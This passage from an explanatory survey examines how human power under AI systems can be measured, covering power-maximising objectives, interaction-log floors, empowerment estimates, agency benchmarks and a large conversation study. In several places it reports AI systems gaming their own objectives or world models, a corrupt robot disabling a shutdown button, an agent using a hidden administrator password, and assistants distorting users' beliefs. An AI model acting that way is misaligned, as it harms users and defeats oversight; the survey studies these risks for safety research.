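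This could change the prediction about the destroy button. Suppose the robot that raises the person's attainable goals from 90 to 100 also has a 1-in-1,000 chance at each step of turning corrupt, after which the person can attain only one goal. Without a destroy button, the expected total penalty inside $L$ is about 9.9. If a button lets people destroy a corrupt robot after one step, but they also destroy a healthy one 1% of the time, the penalty falls to about 1.1, so an uncorrupted robot's objective would favor people having the button. The benefit disappears if a corrupt robot can disable the button, so it has to be out of the robot's reach. Heitzig and Potham don't work through a case like this, and the result depends on a failure rate that designers would have to impose, since an agent estimating its own failure rate might set it at zero.

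### Convenient models of people

$L$ depends on a goal family and on a model of how people behave. If an agent can influence either, the easiest way to raise $L$ may be to change the model without changing anything for people. On the panel with sixteen working buttons, a person with $\beta_h=2$ has 0.80 bits of individual power. If the agent assumes $\beta_h=3$, the calculated power rises to 2.39 bits, although the person makes as many mistakes as before. Heitzig and Potham warn of such "wishful thinking" in training the world model, setting its level of detail and choosing the possible goals.

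Freezing the model of human behaviour before the agent learns its policy, as in the 2025 method, removes the most direct incentive. But it doesn't make the model accurate, and an agent used for a long time will need to update it. The agent also influences the behaviour it predicts. For example, if it predicts that people will follow its suggestions and therefore offers them little else, they will follow the suggestions and the prediction will look correct. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent could use a predictor to estimate what would happen in hypothetical cases where the prediction has no influence, and they call for thorough, independent attempts to break the whole approach.

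Heitzig has since become more explicit about the limits. In a later paper on goal revelation, he, Ruiz-Serra and their colleagues do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself. They announce a companion manuscript on what happens when an AI system maximises it, including how the system could game its own goal family.

### L as a constraint

An agent can also use $L$ as a limit on what it may do while it works towards something else, such as a goal that it has inferred from a user's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham suggest allowing an action only if

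$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\;\le\;\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of keeping aggregate power at its current level forever, so the agent is not allowed to make the expected future worse than that.

Requiring an agent only to maintain people's power removes several of the troubling incentives. The agent gains nothing by opening one more box of switches, or by deceiving two people into cooperating when they already have enough power to satisfy the constraint. It can also help a user who wants to give up some options, for example to land a spacecraft or enter a tunnel, as long as the total stays within the limit.

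But the constraint can let power decline through bad luck. Suppose one person has 2 bits, with $\gamma_r=0.9$ and $\eta=\rho=1$, so the limit is 2.5. The agent considers an action that permanently gives the person either 3 bits, with a probability of 90%, or 0 bits. The action's expected cost is 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.125, which is within the limit. If the gamble fails, the constraint protects only the new level of 0 bits from then on.

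Requiring $L$ never to fall below its starting value would avoid this ratchet, but Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that sometimes no action would meet this requirement. If a drought is going to reduce everyone's options whatever the agent does, the agent needs a rule for choosing among the forbidden actions. It could fall back on maximising $L$, which always gives an answer.

A constraint can also fail if the agent's model is wrong. An agent that could better achieve its goal through a forbidden action has a reason to prefer a model in which that action is allowed.

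### One agent or several

Heitzig and Potham model a single robot among any number of people, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues model one robot and one person. We therefore don't yet know what happens when several AI agents each pursue $L$, and good behaviour by each one may not be enough.

In the earlier example, a shopkeeper can order any of four products through either of two agents' routes, and has 2 bits of power unless both routes close. Each agent decides independently whether to keep its route open, and both maximise the same $L$ with $\beta_r=5$, looking one step ahead with $\eta=\rho=1$. Each route matters only if the other closes, so neither agent has a strong reason to keep its own open. In equilibrium, each agent closes its route about 14% of the time, and both routes close about 2% of the time. A single agent controlling both routes would close both only 0.03% of the time, so splitting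 the decision between two agents with the same objective makes the shopkeeper more than sixty times as likely to lose this power.

Raising $\beta_r$ or letting the agents coordinate would reduce the risk. Coordination is harder if the agents have different versions of $L$. Two companies, for example, might give their agents different goal families, discount factors or lists of people. Each agent could then raise its own $L$ by reducing the power of people who count for less in it, or not at all. The agents' commitments could also conflict. The proof that commitment is optimal doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that no other agent is making commitments at the same time.

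If only one agent pursues $L$, the others are part of its environment, and it has a reason to counteract anything they do that reduces people's power. To do so, it might gather resources and influence. The agent might also lose business to less scrupulous competitors, as Kulveit and colleagues expect of firms that insist on human oversight. How much power it can protect also depends on the situation. For example, it can save the shopkeeper's power if either route is enough, but not if every order needs both agents.

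## Estimating human power in deployed AI systems

The formal measures require a model of every AI agent's policy, and individual power also requires a model of the person. Nobody has such models for a real marketplace or office. Analysts do have logs of what people asked for and got, tests of AI systems, interviews and national statistics. Each source supports a weaker estimate, and most cover one person using one assistant.

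### A lower bound from interaction logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a "satisfaction floor" that an analyst can estimate from logs. The analyst first divides the log into windows, such as one customer's visit to a website, and assumes that the person pursues one goal per window from a family of $N$ goals. The floor then needs two averages:

- $\bar P$ is the share of windows in which the person attains the goal they are pursuing.
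- $\bar K$ is the average number of goals in the family that a window satisfies, whether or not anyone intended them.

The chance rate is $\bar K/N$, which is how often a window would satisfy a goal picked at random. The floor is a lower limit on goal revelation, the amount an onlooker could learn about the person's goal from what happens:

$$\text{goal revelation}\;\ge\;\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

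Suppose there are ten goals, people attain the one they are pursuing 80% of the time, and the chance rate is 10%. The floor on goal revelation is then 0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) = 2.40 − 0.43 = 1.97 bits. The maximum, reached only when the ten goals are equally likely, is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If every failed attempt produces one of the other nine outcomes at random, goal revelation equals the floor, so the floor could not be any higher.

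The proof pairs each window with the goal the person was really pursuing, then with a goal drawn at random. In the example, the window satisfies its goal in 80% of the real pairs and 10% of the shuffled ones. The formula measures how well knowing only whether the window satisfies the goal distinguishes real pairs from shuffled ones. Goal revelation measures how well the full record of events distinguishes them, which must be at least as well. Unlike the earlier floor $B$, this one allows goals to overlap.

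The floor can differ sharply from individual power. Suppose an agent provides eight of the ten goals to everyone, so every window satisfies those eight whatever the person does. People pursuing a random goal succeed 80% of the time, but this is also the chance rate, so the floor is 0 bits. With $\zeta=1$ and no discounting, individual power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because it counts reliable provision as well as control. Reporting $\bar P$, the chance rate and the floor together lets readers see both provision and control.

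### Success rates below chance

The floor measures distance from chance in either direction. If people with ten possible goals always get one of the nine they didn't want, $\bar P$ is 0 and the floor is log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. The person at the rewired panel in case 3, who never gets the outcome on the label, has a floor of 0.42 bits.

The floor can therefore rise when the service gets worse. With a chance rate of 10%, a success rate of 16% gives a floor of 0.025 bits, while a success rate of 2% gives 0.074 bits. Anyone tracking the floor over time has to check whether $\bar P$ is above or below the chance rate.

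This is one reason not to train an AI system to raise the floor, since the system could earn reward by reliably frustrating people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue more generally that rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. For example, an assistant rewarded for a high success rate could steer people towards requests that are easy to fulfil, or persuade them to report that they got what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore propose using the floor to monitor systems, not to train them.

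### What the log has to contain

Estimating $\bar P$ and $\bar K$ requires, in addition to a record of clicks, labels for which goals each window satisfied and which goal the person was pursuing. A program can label the satisfied goals if they are defined as precise patterns of events, such as "the order arrived before Friday". Labeling the pursued goal is harder because people don't always state their goals.

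Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 1,000 independent, correctly labelled windows, an analyst could estimate an 80% success rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the chance rate is known, the floor would be between about 1.84 and 2.10 bits.

The theorem also assumes that people are equally likely to pursue each goal. An analyst can correct for rare goals by giving them extra weight, but not for goals that nobody pursues any more. Suppose a shopkeeper used to ask an ordering agent for any of ten products. The agent becomes unreliable for five of them, so the shopkeeper now orders only the other five and always gets them, which makes the logged success rate 100%. If the analyst still enters ten goals and a 10% chance rate, the formula gives 3.32 bits, but a choice among five products can reveal at most 2.32 bits. The supposed lower limit has risen above the true value even though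 the shopkeeper has lost options.

The proof of this floor would also work with many AI agents, but the data would be hard to get. The log of a shopkeeper's shopping assistant may end when the assistant places an order with a wholesaler's agent, and the bank's agent may later block the payment. To find out whether the shopkeeper got the goods, an analyst would have to combine logs from three companies or ask the shopkeeper.

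### The empowerment of language-model agents

Researchers have estimated empowerment in realistic software, but for AI agents rather than humans. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate effective empowerment, which is the information an agent's actions carry about later states when the agent behaves as it normally does. They wanted to evaluate agents without writing a test for every skill.

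This is difficult with text because the same state can be described in many ways. A program that counts states would treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. The researchers' estimator, EELMA, uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning end up close together. It then uses contrastive learning, as Myers and colleagues' training method for assistants does, to estimate how much each action mattered.

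The researchers first tested EELMA on two text games where they could also calculate the true values directly, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When they randomly reworded the descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits on the grid and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for direct counting.

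They then used WebArena, a set of mock websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of the four types of site, models with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site they found no relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. They tested only four models, and the correlation with all the sites pooled was 0.39.

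EELMA failed in two ways that matter for applying it to people. One model scored high on the mock Reddit site because in 40% of its runs it left for real websites, where it could do many things unrelated to the task. In the retail section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, smaller models invented invalid commands, and EELMA counted the variety of resulting error messages as influence. Both cases resemble the toggle board, where a person has many switches to flip but no way to get what they want.

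The researchers also hid the administrator's password on a page of a mock shop. One agent found it and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits when the agent entered valid login details and −0.09 bits when it entered invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true mutual information can't, because the estimator is approximate. This suggests that a monitor could flag moments when an agent gains access to more of a system, without a list of forbidden actions.

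But such a rise doesn't show whether the shop's owner gained a useful helper or lost control of the shop. To measure the owner's empowerment, researchers would need records of what the owner saw and did and of the later state of the shop, and they would have to treat every AI agent as part of the surroundings. The owner would also need to behave in varied ways, because an owner who approves the same order every week provides almost no information about what would happen if they refused. Song and colleagues gave their agents randomly chosen goals and collected 800 to 1,600 runs per game. Researchers could assign goals to volunteers, but few people would let a researcher randomise how their business is run.

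### Simulated requests to 25 assistants

Another approach is to test whether an assistant behaves in ways that should support people's ability to direct their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. It tests six behaviours with 500 simulated requests each. A language model wrote 3,000 candidate requests per behaviour, and automatic filters selected a varied set from the best. Another model graded each answer, starting from ten points and deducting points for each listed fault.

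The table gives the average scores of 25 language models as a percentage of the maximum.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts a user's unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, when it costs them money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim that the user made in passing | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, who has asked the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
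| Encourage learning | Guides a student without stating the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the request leaves out | 24.2% |

No developer's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. Some results were also fragile. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit.

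To check the grading, the researchers asked 468 people to judge 900 of the answers. The grading model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32. The grading model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a panel of raters, but the low agreement among people suggests that they don't share a clear idea of which answers support agency.

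The benchmark's choice of behaviours is also open to dispute. It penalises an assistant for making a decision that the user explicitly delegated, although delegating can be a good use of one's power. It rewards clarifying questions in general, but a question raises individual power only if the better answer makes up for the delay. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such trade-offs and discourage developers from treating the scores as a target.

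Each of these tests consists of one request and one answer from one assistant, with no real user. They can't show whether anyone later achieved more or less, or what happens when the assistant deals with other agents. An assistant could get full marks and still leave its user with only standard baskets if the wholesaler's agent will sell nothing else.

### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

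In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

Unlike every measure of power discussed so far, this definition counts a prisoner as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values, however few options they have. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's values. On the panel of four buttons, the definition would cover the person who trusts the wrong labels in case 3 but would miss the person in case 1 who knows that an agent has taken away two of the outcomes.

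A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as an assistant confirming a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, for example someone in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which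 made up about 40% of use.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some, for example, had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But rating errors could also inflate the figures. If the model wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

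The trend analysis used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, because the rate also rose within those topics. The remaining rise could come from changes in the models, users becoming more willing to confide in them, or a change in who leaves ratings.

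Users who had actually adopted a distorted belief because of a conversation gave the conversation a thumbs up more often than average, while those who had acted against their values did so much less often. People can regret an action once they recognise it as a mistake, but a false belief still seems true to the person who holds it.

Each conversation in the study involves one person and one assistant, and the researchers couldn't track anyone across conversations. The results therefore show how an adviser can affect a person's judgement, but not how multiple agents together affect what the person can get done. For example, a user could be well informed after every conversation and still find that no agent will grant an exception.

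### What daily users say about their own agency

Interviews can cover a longer period than a single conversation. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a team that included Google researchers followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore from April to June 2025. The team used diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices.

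Participants most often described a stronger sense of being able to shape their lives. They reported gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer reported gains in dealing with institutions, although one father said AI helped him judge whether clinicians knew enough about his son's autism.

Errors did little to discourage these users. One business owner relied on a chatbot to build an investor presentation, and the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she felt it had brought her much closer to her potential.

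Some of the reported gains are tangible, such as higher pay or a repaired door. But interviews can't show whether a pay rise would have happened anyway, and the study had no comparison group. It also recruited only daily chatbot users, which excluded people who had tried chatbots and given up. Beacock and colleagues accept that an immediate boost to perceived agency may not bring material effects or lasting capacity. Several participants worried about this too. One resisted the urge to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb".

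People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power gives extra weight to people with few options, so these gains would count heavily if they were real. Participants rarely felt they had more influence over society, and one described feeling powerless about AI's effects on society. Their answers are consistent with people gaining power over their own affairs while losing a share of influence over everything else, but 51 interviews can't establish that this is happening.

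Self-reports have a deeper weakness if AI systems change what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but that a loss of cultural power goes unnoticed because people judge their culture by preferences it has formed. A shift driven by AI then feels like a change of taste. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it, and taken to its limit the argument would cast doubt on almost any population that seems content. Still, it gives a reason to measure capabilities over a fixed, broad family of goals, since that measure continues to count goals people have stopped wanting.

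### Indicators for a whole society

Gradual disempowerment is mainly a concern about economies, cultures and states, which conversation logs do not cover. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for each.

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the amount AI systems spend without supervision |
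| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people created; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are |
| State | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security; how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

Researchers also want to track how a change in one system affects the others, for instance through AI's role in lobbying. They still have to identify the thresholds beyond which people can't recover their influence, and to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces them.

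Most of these indicators measure what AI systems do rather than what people could do. AI's share of GDP could rise while owners and voters remained able to reverse any decision, or stay level while people lost control of the few decisions that matter most. Legislation can also become more complex without AI.

The effect of democratic mechanisms comes closest to a measure of power, because it concerns what happens when people try to get something. The reasoning behind the satisfaction floor would apply here too. Suppose 60% of the proposals that most voters support become law. If only 20% of other proposals do, voters may have considerable influence, but if 60% of the others do too, public support makes no visible difference. Even a large gap wouldn't prove influence, since voters and lobbyists may want the same laws.

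A single figure for humanity's power is even harder to define. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions, so there is no obvious goal family to measure against. They also say humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail independently. An analyst might therefore track how many banks, courts and wholesalers depend on the same few AI models, since those institutions could all fail people in the same way at once.

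*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes its 0-to-1 score for human influence as conceptual shorthand, and the value depends on which assessment the analyst chooses. A low score means that people have little influence at one moment. To call that disempowerment permanent, an analyst would also have to show that people have no realistic way to regain influence, which no current statistic can establish.

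No study from 2026 appears to have computed these indicators together for any country. *Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with the original argument about gradual disempowerment, supplies a small part of one cultural indicator. The researchers examined 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment to the AI system. Users most often treated the system as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. The data come from one company's assistant. The researchers couldn't link conversations, so they can't show how many people had such a relationship or how long it lasted.
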